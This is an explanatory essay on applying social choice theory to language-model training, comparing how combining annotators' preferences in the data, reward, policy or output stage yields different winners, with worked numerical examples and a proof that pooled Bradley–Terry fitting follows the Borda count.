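# Where to combine people's values when training an AI: in the data, the reward, the policy or the output

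## The training pipeline and the four places where preferences can be combined

In AI, preference aggregation is the step that combines many people's judgments into one standard for how a system behaves. A language model that serves millions of people usually has one set of trained behaviours, but those people disagree about things like how blunt medical advice should be and whether a chatbot should offer a view on abortion. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide when their members want different things, has addressed this problem in elections since the 1950s. In the past few years, researchers have begun to apply it to training language models.

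An AI developer can combine people's preferences at any of four points, called aggregation stages. The first is the preference data, which records which of two responses a person preferred. The second is the reward function, a rule that gives each response a number for how good it is. The third is the policy, which is the system's behaviour written as probabilities over responses. The fourth is the output, where the preferences are combined each time somebody uses the system.

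### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. This makes it good at continuing documents but rather poor at answering questions, so they train it further on human judgments. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described RLHF as the primary strategy that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used to make their pretrained models more capable and controllable.

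*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, which produces the reference policy. This model then writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices make up the preference data.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a learned reward function that predicts those choices. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends on their rewards r(A) and r(B) as follows:

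P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference r(A) − r(B), so only differences matter. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The reward model is typically a neural network, often the reference model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so it can score responses that no annotator saw.

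Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scores well. A penalty holds it back. The algorithm maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference: it is the average, over the responses the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it learned from, and without a restraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

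The problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each response y the probability

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that the reference policy writes equally often, and let one have a reward 0.4 higher than the other. With β = 1 the trained policy writes the better one about 60% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so about 98% of the time. (Some of the literature writes β for the inverse quantity, so that a larger value loosens the tie to the reference.) In use, the system draws its responses from these probabilities, and the same prompt can get different answers on different occasions.

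Solving the formula for the reward shows that the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of policy(y)/reference(y), plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so the shared term cancels, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method as direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and has the same optimum, so the assumption has the same effect on disagreement.

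### What happens when the annotators disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single reward function and treats choices that go against it as noise. This is reasonable if the annotators share a standard and sometimes make mistakes, but much less so if they hold different standards. Suppose that one community, 60% of the population, always prefers A to B, and another, the remaining 40%, always prefers B to A. The best-fitting reward gap is about 0.4 in favour of A, because the logistic function of 0.4 is about 0.6.

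Nobody holds this view. A reward model fitted to the first community alone would favour A by an enormous gap, and one fitted to the second alone would favour B by just as much. The figure of 0.4 is a compromise between them, set by the training loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes fitting a reward model to conflicting judgments as aggregation. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that the procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and hides how it resolves their disagreements. With more than two responses, the compromise amounts, under ideal conditions, to the Borda count, an old voting rule.

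So a developer who trains on pooled comparisons has already chosen a voting rule, perhaps without meaning to. The remaining questions are whether to choose the rule deliberately and at which stage to apply it.

### Where the combining can happen

Conitzer and colleagues start with a simplified version of RLHF in which one annotator ranks several responses to each prompt, and describe four points where developers could add an explicit collective decision.

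The earliest place to combine preferences is in the data, before anyone fits a reward model. A small jury ranks the same responses instead of one annotator, and a voting rule merges their rankings into one. The rest of the pipeline runs as before. This approach is appealing because people only have to provide rankings.

A developer can also keep people's preferences separate until a later stage. In the version that combines ratings, the developer trains a model to predict how a person would rate a response, given a description of that person. The developer then assembles a sample of descriptions that mirrors the population the system will affect, predicts a rating for each member, and combines the ratings, for instance by averaging, in the reward function used for reinforcement learning. An unrepresentative pool of annotators does less damage in this design because the developer can reweight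 the sample, but this helps only to the extent that the predictions are accurate for kinds of people who were not among the annotators.

The same predicted ratings can serve as ballots. A voting rule picks one winning response to each prompt, and the language model learns to imitate the winners through supervised training. This design falls somewhere between the reward stage and the policy stage, because it combines preferences into a training target without building a collective reward function. The rule could also elect three winners, which the system would merge into a single answer listing three typical views.

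The most radical proposal combines preferences in the output, with no preference training of the language model. When a prompt arrives, the pretrained model writes many candidate responses, a simulated panel of people votes on them, and the system returns the winner. However, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that complex collective procedures are typically infeasible while the model is in use, and that developers must turn collective input into general principles beforehand.

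Methods at the policy stage proper choose among whole ways of behaving. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers a system that acts in a series of situations, where each person has their own reward function and hence a policy that would suit them best. Each person can in principle rank every policy by the reward it would earn them, and a voting rule can then choose among the policies. Ranking the policies one by one is infeasible because their number grows exponentially with the number of situations. The paper instead describes a policy by its occupancy measure, meaning how often it visits each pair of situation and action. This turns the set of all policies into a geometric shape whose volume a computer can estimate.

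Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues survey, trains the policy differently, without a reward function. It looks for the policy whose responses do best against the strongest rival policy in head-to-head comparisons judged by the population. The preferences are combined only when training settles on that policy.

Real systems usually combine preferences at more than one stage. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments take a majority vote among annotators on each pair of responses and then fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to the results, so they combine preferences twice before reinforcement learning begins. Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles, can add an earlier round if members of the public choose the principles. Bachmann and colleagues extend the list of stages to include the choice of training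 data, the model's architecture and the decision whether to build the system at all. The order matters because each round works only with what the previous one passed on. If a majority vote has removed a minority's choices from the data, designing the reward function carefully will not restore them.

### Properties for judging a rule

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by listing properties that a good rule should have and checking which rules have them. Seven of these properties matter most when choosing the stage at which to combine preferences.

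*Unanimity*, also called Pareto efficiency, is the least controversial. If everyone prefers one response to another, the combined result should rank it higher. For example, when every annotator prefers the correct dose of a medicine to a wrong one, the reward model should give the correct dose the higher score. Some authors reserve the name Pareto efficiency for a slightly stronger condition that also covers cases where some people are indifferent. Unanimity doesn't address fairness, and as Bachmann and colleagues point out, an outcome that is ideal for one person and terrible for all the others can satisfy it.

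*Anonymity* means that the result doesn't depend on who holds which view. If a nurse and a student swap their labels before submitting them, the trained model is the same. A system that ignores everybody also satisfies anonymity, and developers may not want the property for some questions, such as medical ones on which the nurse knows more.

A Condorcet winner is a response that wins a majority vote against each of the others, and a rule has *Condorcet consistency* if it chooses that response whenever one exists. If a short answer beats a long one by 55 to 45 and a humorous one by 60 to 40, such a rule picks the short answer. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, although no individual voter's ranking is circular.

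*Independence of clones* means that adding near-duplicates of an option doesn't change the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group want the Chinese restaurant and 48% the Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins if only first choices are counted. The property matters more here than in most elections because a language model can produce any number of paraphrases of the same answer.

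A rule that uses numbers has *scale invariance* if its result stays the same when one person's reward function is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it. Suppose Ann rates A above B by 1 and Ben rates B above A by 1.5. Adding their rewards favours B, but if Ann's numbers double, the sum favours A, although her preferences haven't changed. Alamdari and colleagues treat this as a serious defect of adding rewards, because the same behaviour suits Ann best under both sets of numbers, so someone observing that behaviour could not tell which set is hers.

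*Proportionality* gives groups influence in line with their size. Under one version, a community with 30% of the population should settle at least 30% of the decisions. Under another, which Alamdari and colleagues adapt to policies, it should be able to veto the 30% of options it likes least. Proportionality is in tension with Condorcet consistency. When 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a Condorcet-consistent policy always answers A, while a policy that matches the population answers B 40% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with an adjustable setting that moves between these two targets, which suggests that a policy can't fully meet both.

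*Resistance to strategic reports* means that nobody gains by misstating a preference. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite the classical result that with three or more possible winners, every deterministic voting rule except a dictatorship can be manipulated. Kim and colleagues instead limit how much a group can gain, based on its share of the population.

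No rule for combining preferences has every property one might want. Kenneth Arrow gave the most famous proof of this in 1951. He showed that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent collective ranking while satisfying both unanimity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second condition means that the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A against B.

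Social choice theorists usually respond to the theorem by giving up the independence condition, not by concluding, as some people do, that collective choice is futile. This leaves many workable rules, and theorists argue about which to use because the rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. On the 23 ballots above, the Borda count, which awards points by position, puts C first. Instant run-off, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects B. The theorem also applies only to rankings, so a rule that uses how strongly people feel can avoid its result if someone can measure those strengths and compare them between people.

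### How training differs from an election

These properties come from a world of ballots and candidates, and two features of AI training complicate the transfer.

The system must generalise beyond the preferences it was trained on. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast preference training with elections. Voters can typically rank every candidate, but each annotator sees only a tiny sample from an unlimited space of prompts and responses, and the reward model must score responses that nobody rated. The annotators are also a sample, and not always a representative one. A property such as unanimity therefore has to hold for unseen responses and for people who weren't consulted, which is much harder than satisfying it on the recorded comparisons.

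Dai and Fleisig adapt several properties, and their work illustrates how easily restating a property can change it. Their version of Condorcet consistency replaces the number of people who prefer one option to another with the average difference in reward across the population. A minority with large enough reward differences can then outweigh a majority, which the original property rules out.

The other feature is that the final policy is what matters. Unlike an election result, a reward model is an intermediate product, and its good properties can be lost later in the pipeline. In the earlier example of two communities, the 60–40 split produced a reward gap of 0.4, which accurately reflects the split. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, training with β = 0.1 yields a system that answers A 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer B hardly ever see it. If the reference policy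 produces A only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 raises that to only about 1.5%, even though 60% prefer A.

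## How the same preferences give different results at different stages

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot what a diagnosis means, and that three responses are possible. A is short and technical, B is longer and also technical, and C avoids technical terms. The population consists of three communities, each with its own reward function:

| Community | Share of population | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
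|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 35% | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 25% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Members of community 2 can barely understand A or B, so they value C highly. For now, the example assumes that the numbers are known and comparable between communities, although both assumptions are contentious. The reference policy produces each response with probability 1/3, and β is 1. The Bradley–Terry model uses a community's rewards to give the probability that a member chooses each of two responses.

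### Three possible winners

At the data stage, the developer pools comparisons from a representative sample without recording who made them. Community 1 prefers A to B in 73% of comparisons and the other two communities in 27%, so the pooled figure is 0.40 × 73% + 0.60 × 27%, or about 45%. The same calculation gives 54% for A against C and 51% for B against C. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, which is 0.49 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.48 for C. The pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score, as Halpern and colleagues show, so B comes first. But the fitted rewards are only about −0.01 for A, 0.08 for B and −0.06 for C, so the trained policy hardly differs from the reference.

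If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair first, B wins again because it beats both A and C. This makes B the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery (a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average) would also always pick B. But the trained policy is quite different. With a large panel for each pair, every panel prefers B to A, B to C and A to C. No label contradicts this order, so the fit keeps improving as the reward gaps widen, and unless something limits training, the system ends up answering B almost every time. Small panels weaken this effect, because a majority of five randomly chosen annotators would prefer B to C only about 52% of the time.

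At the reward stage, the developer learns each community's reward function separately and averages them by population share. A scores 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05, B scores 1.25 and C scores 0.35 × 8 = 2.80. The best policy for this average writes C 72% of the time.

At the policy stage, the developer trains one model per community. Community 1's model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Community 3's model writes them with probabilities 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and community 2's model writes C more than 99.8% of the time. The weighted arithmetic mean of these policies gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.26 and 0.41, so C leads by much less than before.

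At the output stage, each community's model could submit the response it is most likely to write, with votes weighted by community size. A wins with 40% of the vote, against 35% for C and 25% for B, even though communities 2 and 3, which together make up 60% of the population, both prefer B to A.

| Where and how the developer combines preferences | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | First |
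|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, pooled comparisons | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 | B |
| Data, majority label for each pair | near 0 | near 1 | near 0 | B |
| Reward, weighted average | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 | C |
| Reward, each community rescaled to 0–1 and then averaged | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 | A |
| Policy, weighted arithmetic mean | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.41 | C |
| Output, vote on favourites | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |

(Some rows don't add up to 1 because of rounding.)

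The fourth row addresses the worry that community 2's members may simply use bigger numbers than everyone else. If the developer rescales each community's rewards to run from 0 to 1, community 2's become 0, 0.125 and 1, and the averages become 0.525 for A, 0.494 for B and 0.350 for C. The reward-stage winner changes from C to A, although no community has changed its order of preference or the relative size of the gaps between its rewards.

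The choice of stage doesn't settle the result by itself, because a developer can make different choices within one stage, such as how to normalise the rewards. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) treats reward models as identified only up to rescaling, and normalises the scores so that the weights keep a stable meaning. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that subtract the lowest reward and methods that also divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting a constant from one community's rewards can't change the winner, because it shifts every response's average equally, but dividing can. In this example, subtracting the minimum leaves C first, and dividing by the standard deviation puts A first.

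### Why the winners differ

The results differ most for C because the logistic function limits the effect of a large reward gap. It turns community 2's reward gap of 8 between C and A into a 99.97% chance of choosing C, and a gap of 8,000 would raise that only to practically 100%. If community 2's reward for C rose from 8 to 8,000, C's Borda score would rise only from 0.4759 to 0.4761, and B would still win. The average reward has no such limit. At the reward stage, C comes first once community 2's reward for it exceeds about 3.6, and its lead grows as that reward rises.

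*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives a close parallel. Three agents each align a model to their own preferences while repeatedly adjusting it towards the others' models. One agent has a quarter of the influence and prefers the first response to the second by 6 points. The other two prefer the second by 1 point. With these same preferences, the winner depends on what the agents judge responses against. If they use a fixed standard, the process maximises the influence-weighted sum of rewards, and the first response wins by 1.5 to 0.75. If they judge responses against one another's current behaviour, only the chance of winning a comparison counts. Even if the first agent always chose the first response, this would add only 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 beyond an even split. The other two choose the second response 73% of the time, which adds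 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17, so the second response wins.

The arithmetic mean of policies also limits how much each community can influence the output. Community 2 has 35% of the weight, so its model can add at most 0.35 to the probability of any response, however strongly its members feel. The other communities can't cancel what it adds, because their models can only add probability.

Majority labels also lose the size of the majority. B's lead over C is under three percentage points and its lead over A is about nine, but both become the same label. A developer who receives only these labels can't tell a nearly evenly split population from a unanimous one.

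The vote on favourites differs from the mean of the policies because taking the maximum before averaging can give a different result from taking it afterwards. A leads with 40% if each model picks its most probable response and the developer then counts the picks, but C leads with 41% if the developer averages the probabilities and then picks the highest. Picking favourites first ignores that community 2 is almost certain about its favourite, while communities 1 and 3 spread a third of their probability over other responses.

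The KL penalty, which developers usually tune for technical reasons, can also change the collective choice. At β = 0.1 every community's model is nearly certain of its favourite, so the arithmetic mean becomes roughly 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.35 for C, and A overtakes C.

### When combining rewards and combining policies agree

There is a way of averaging policies that always matches the reward stage. Under the KL penalty, community i's best policy is

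policy_i(y) = reference(y) × exp(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i

Raise each community's policy to the power of its population share w_i and multiply the results. The exponents add up:

policy_1(y)^w_1 × policy_2(y)^w_2 × policy_3(y)^w_3 = reference(y) × exp((w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y) + w_3 r_3(y))/β) / constant

The reference appears to the power of one because the shares sum to one. Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted average reward. So the weighted geometric mean of the individual policies, rescaled to sum to one, is the policy the developer would get by averaging the rewards and training once. In the example, the products are 0.036 for A, 0.044 for B and 0.209 for C. Dividing each by their total gives 0.13, 0.15 and 0.72, the same as at the reward stage, whereas the arithmetic mean gave 0.33, 0.26 and 0.41.

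*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general version in which the weights need not sum to one. The reference policy is then raised to the power of one minus the sum of the weights. If three communities each have a weight of 1, so that their rewards are added instead of averaged, that power is −2, and the developer has to divide by the square of the reference policy.

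Wang and colleagues use the identity to avoid training a new model for the combined reward. They also show that it applies when the developer has the more egalitarian aim of maximising the lowest of the (suitably normalised) rewards. In that case the best policy is still a weighted geometric mean, but an optimisation procedure sets the weights.

The agreement holds only if every model starts from the same reference policy, uses the same β, and reaches its best policy, which real training only approximates. Halving β for one community has the same effect on its model as doubling its rewards, so a developer who tunes β separately for each community unintentionally changes how much influence each one has.

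*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows with an example that some penalty is also essential. One response earns a reward of 1 from the first reward function and −1 from the second, and another earns the reverse. A third response earns ½ from both and a fourth earns 0 from both, so the third is the best compromise. Without a penalty, each model writes only the response its own reward function scores highest, so nobody could tell from the two models whether the third or the fourth response is the compromise. With a penalty, each model also gives some probability to its second and third choices, and these probabilities can be used to identify the compromise.

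Taking the geometric mean of the policies gives exactly the same result as combining at the reward stage, so it is just as sensitive to the size of each community's rewards. A policy-stage rule can avoid this sensitivity by ignoring reward sizes. Quantile fairness, for example, uses only how high a policy ranks in each person's own ordering.

The two means also differ in how much one community's rejection of an option lowers its final probability. C gets 72% under the geometric mean mainly because community 2's model gives A a probability of 0.0003 and B one of 0.0009. Even raised to the power 0.35, these numbers are small enough that multiplying by them nearly removes A and B. Communities 1 and 3 give C 9%, which is low but not low enough to have the same effect on C.

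*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this contrast when a single student model learns from several teachers. In one case, an expert teacher with 90% of the weight gives the correct response a probability of 0.99. As the other teacher's probability for that response falls towards zero, so does the geometric mean, while the arithmetic mean stays above 0.89. If the other teacher instead spreads its probability evenly over ten responses, the geometric mean is higher, at about 0.98 compared with 0.90 for the arithmetic mean.

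For communities, this means the geometric mean gives indifferent people little influence and lets a strongly opposed minority block a response. Blocking is worrying when a model has given the response a very low probability by mistake, rather than because people oppose it. The geometric mean depends heavily on these very low probabilities, which are probably among the model's least reliable.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

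Statisticians faced the same choice decades ago when they combined experts' probability forecasts. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the forecasts, and the logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The two can give very different results, as in an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) where one expert puts an event's probability at 0.001 and another puts it at 0.5. With equal weights, the linear pool gives about 0.25 and the logarithmic pool about 0.03.

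In 1986, Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed the literature on pooling experts' forecasts. One of the main arguments for the logarithmic pool is that it can be applied before or after updating on new evidence. If all the experts receive the same evidence and the weights sum to one, updating each forecast by Bayes' rule and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits the axiom to Madansky. With the linear pool, the order usually affects the result. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), the logarithmic pool is the only kind with this property among pools where the probability of each outcome depends only on that outcome and the experts' probabilities for it.

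The formula for the best policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence, so the result carries over to a reward that everyone shares. Suppose reviewers find an error in C, and every community's reward for it falls by 2. If the developer averages the original policies arithmetically and then trains on this penalty, C's probability drops from 0.41 to 0.09. If the developer trains each community's model on the penalty first and then averages, C's probability drops only to 0.36, because community 2's model still writes C 99% of the time. With the geometric mean, C's probability is 0.26 in either order, which is also the result of subtracting 2 from C's average reward and training once.

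The analogy has a limit. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out that external Bayesianity applies only to evidence that all the experts share. The communities' reward functions are more like data that each expert holds separately. Bayes' rule would multiply separate pieces of evidence at full strength, which corresponds to adding the rewards, whereas the geometric mean counts each one only in proportion to its weight. The identity between policies and average rewards is closely related to the older theorem but needs its own proof, which takes a few lines of algebra.

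The linear pool has a different advantage, called coherent marginalisation, which the logarithmic pool lacks. If an event can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, pooling the experts' probabilities for each way and adding the results gives the same answer as pooling their probabilities for the whole event. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a finding by O'Hagan and colleagues that no formula has both properties, though adopting one expert's opinion is a trivial exception. It also notes that Lindley, and Genest and Zidek themselves, doubted whether either test was appropriate, because a pooled forecast is nobody's belief and need not behave like one person's.

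That doubt is stronger for preferences. Forecasters are trying to estimate something true, which is a reason to want their combined view to respond properly to evidence. Vojnović observes that there is no such truth when agents hold conflicting preferences. External Bayesianity explains why the order of steps doesn't matter for a geometric mean, but it gives no reason to think the result is fairer to the three communities.

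### Combining models one token at a time

The identity suggests that a developer could serve many different mixtures of values by training one model for each community or objective and combining the models only when someone asks a question. The developer could then change the weight on each model without retraining.

The formula applies to complete responses, and a language model has far too many possible responses to list. But the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Adding up the models' logits, each multiplied by its weight, gives the weighted geometric mean of their next-token probabilities. Shi and colleagues approximate the formula by choosing each token this way, in a method they call multi-objective decoding. Liu and colleagues use the same approximation to blend a trained model with its reference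 model.

Multiplying models' probabilities token by token can give different results from multiplying their probabilities for whole responses. Suppose that two equally weighted models advise a patient about an operation. Both begin with "You should" half the time and with "It depends" half the time. After "It depends" they continue identically. After "You should", one recommends the operation 99% of the time and the other recommends waiting 99% of the time. Combining them token by token gives "You should" half the time, because both models assign the same probabilities to the first words. The geometric mean over complete responses gives that opening only about 17% of the time, because each recommendation that follows it is very unlikely under one of the models.

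This is another example of the failure of coherent marginalisation. The chance of an opening is the sum of the chances of all the responses that begin with it, and the logarithmic pool of those sums isn't the sum of the pooled chances. Di and colleagues give the exact correction, which multiplies each token's combined score by a factor that adds up the scores of everything that could follow.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite difficulty. Averaging the models' token probabilities gives the correct probabilities for the first token, but after that the weights have to shift towards the models that were more likely to have written the text so far. An easy exact method is to pick one community at random, with probability proportional to its size, and let its model write the whole answer.

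Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured how far token-by-token multiplication can go wrong. They gave the small model GPT-2 the beginnings of two sentences, one about a favourite physicist and one about a favourite author, and looked for completions that suited both. Multiplying token by token favoured bland phrases such as "a great guy", because their first words are common after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured names such as Carl Sagan. As a check, they scored the 200 completions under a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author. The correlation with those scores was 0.958 for the whole-completion method and 0.090 for the token-by-token one. The gap is large, though this is a toy experiment on an old model.

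Some methods reduce the error. Chan and colleagues' method generates several partial responses in parallel, weights each by how well it fits the whole-response target, and regularly replaces low-weight ones with copies of high-weight ones. The result approaches the exact geometric mean as the number of partial responses grows. *MAVIS* (2025) instead trains a value model for each objective to estimate how well an unfinished response is likely to score on that objective once complete.

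The exact geometric mean of two models' distributions over whole responses can give worse results than multiplying their probabilities token by token. Di and colleagues consider an expert with 90% of the weight and a second model that picks tokens at random. The expert chooses the correct first token 99% of the time and then continues confidently, but after a wrong first token the expert also continues at random. Token-by-token multiplication gives the correct opening a probability of 0.98 at any response length. Under the exact geometric mean, that probability falls to about 0.85 for responses of 40 tokens, and from 68 tokens the wrong opening is more likely. The second model slightly flattens the expert's probabilities at every step, and over a long response this favours openings with many mediocre continuations over those with a few good ones.

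In practice the approximation has worked fairly well. Shi and colleagues combined models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and with equal weights their method got 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters. It did better than retraining on the combined reward at a summarisation task, but worse at balancing harmlessness against humour. If every model were fully optimised and the combination exact, retraining could never do worse, so its worse result on summarisation suggests that training error matters too. Liu and colleagues found that their blends behaved much like retrained models, but on one accuracy measure the gap widened as they pushed the blend further from the reference model than the trained model was.

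## The case for combining preference data before training

If a developer combines preferences in the data, they produce a single set of comparisons, and the rest of the training runs exactly as it would with one annotator. They can do this without deciding which communities exist and who belongs to them, which combining rewards or policies would require. They also avoid needing at least a reward function for each community, as they would if they combined rewards, or a trained model for each, as they would if they combined policies.

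The most attractive design is Conitzer and colleagues' jury, with a voting rule that merges its members' rankings. If nine people rank the same four answers to a medical question, the merged ranking gives the developer six pairwise comparisons, just as a single annotator's ranking would. The developer can publish the rule and outsiders can object to it, whereas most people would never notice a rule implicit in a training loss. And because every juror has ranked every answer, the theorems of social choice apply to the jury's decision without any assumption about how rewards produce choices. Ranked pairs, for instance, always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, and near-copies of an answer don't affect its result.

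Rankings don't record how much better a person thinks one answer is than another, but the main cost of a jury is labour. Xiao, Shi and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that even a second labeller per comparison would effectively double the annotation bill, and a jury of nine would cost far more.

### The data format determines the voting rule

Without a jury, the voting rule depends on how the developer collects and stores the judgments.

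| Data that the developer trains on | What an unrestricted fit ranks responses by |
|---|---|
| Every individual comparison, pooled | Borda score |
| One majority label for each pair | Copeland score |
| Numerical ratings, fitted by least squares | Average rating |
| Accept-or-reject judgments, fitted by least squares | Share of people who accept the response |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why a rule for combining judgments is unavoidable. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The most important example here is the annotator's identity, but the instructions the annotator followed can also be hidden context. A reward model that gives each response one score has to merge the judgments across these contexts. Least-squares regression on ratings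 produces the average utility, while the usual Bradley–Terry fit to comparisons produces a score that follows the Borda count.

The format also limits what people can express. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses, with three participants to a prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would discard a response that most of the participants accepted. The responses in position C won only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. *Hidden Consensus* attributes this breadth to different cultural and historical outlooks. For example, Malaysians can reasonably date their country's independence to 1957 or to 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined. But the 79% figure is weak evidence for that explanation, because participants accepted about 65% of all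 responses, and random acceptance at that rate would give at least two responses majority support on about 80% of prompts. The study does show that a forced choice between responses hides how many of them people would accept.

### Why pooled comparisons give a Borda count

The proof considers one prompt and a fixed list of candidate responses. It assumes that the developer knows, for every pair of responses y and z, the share P(y beats z) of the population that prefers y to z; that every pair counts equally; and that the reward model can give each response any score. The reward is written r, and σ is the logistic function.

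1. Training minimises a loss. The part of the loss that comes from the pair y and z is

   −P(y beats z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z beats y) × log σ(r(z) − r(y))

2. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). As r(y) rises, this part of the loss therefore changes at the rate

   σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)

   which is the predicted share of people who prefer y minus the actual share.

3. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero over all the rivals of y. So for every response y,

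   sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y beats z)

   Dividing the right-hand side by the number of rivals gives the Borda score of y.

4. Now count each response as tying with itself, which adds ½ to both sides. The left-hand side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the candidates. This is the same function for every response, and it always rises with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse is also true.

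The third step means that the fitted rewards predict each response's average win rate correctly, even when they get the individual match-ups wrong. In the example of the three communities, 55% of the population's choices favour B over A and 51% favour B over C. The fitted rewards predict 52% and 54%, which are both wrong but have the correct average of 53%.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the third step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for preference learning with hidden context. They added a small penalty on large rewards, because otherwise the loss may have no minimum. The penalty adds a term to the left-hand side that rises with r(y), so the last step still works.

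This result depends on assumptions about the data and the reward model. If responses come from a model that writes some of them more often than others, the Borda score measures how well a response does against that mix of responses. If a developer collects many comparisons for some pairs and few for others, in no consistent pattern, the ranking can change. Real reward models also can't assign arbitrary scores to every response, and this restriction can make them contradict even a unanimous preference.

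People disagree about whether the Borda count is a good rule. Suppose that 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A gets 60% of the vote against each rival, so its Borda score is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its score is 0.7 and it wins, although most people rank A first. Defenders would say that B is the better collective choice because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers in this way, and also report the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

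### What majority labels change

With majority labels, P(y beats z) is always 1 or 0, so the right-hand side of the equation in the third step counts the rivals that y beats by majority. This count is the Copeland score, and the reward now ranks responses by it. In the example above, A has two majority wins and B has one, so A moves into first place.

Xiao and colleagues proved this result and used it to show that, if every voter supplies a complete ranking, fitting to majority labels satisfies unanimity and Condorcet consistency. It also ranks first any response that more than half the voters rank first. Of these properties, the pooled fit guarantees only unanimity. Using majority labels therefore changes the voting rule, though developers who use them often think of the step as removing noise.

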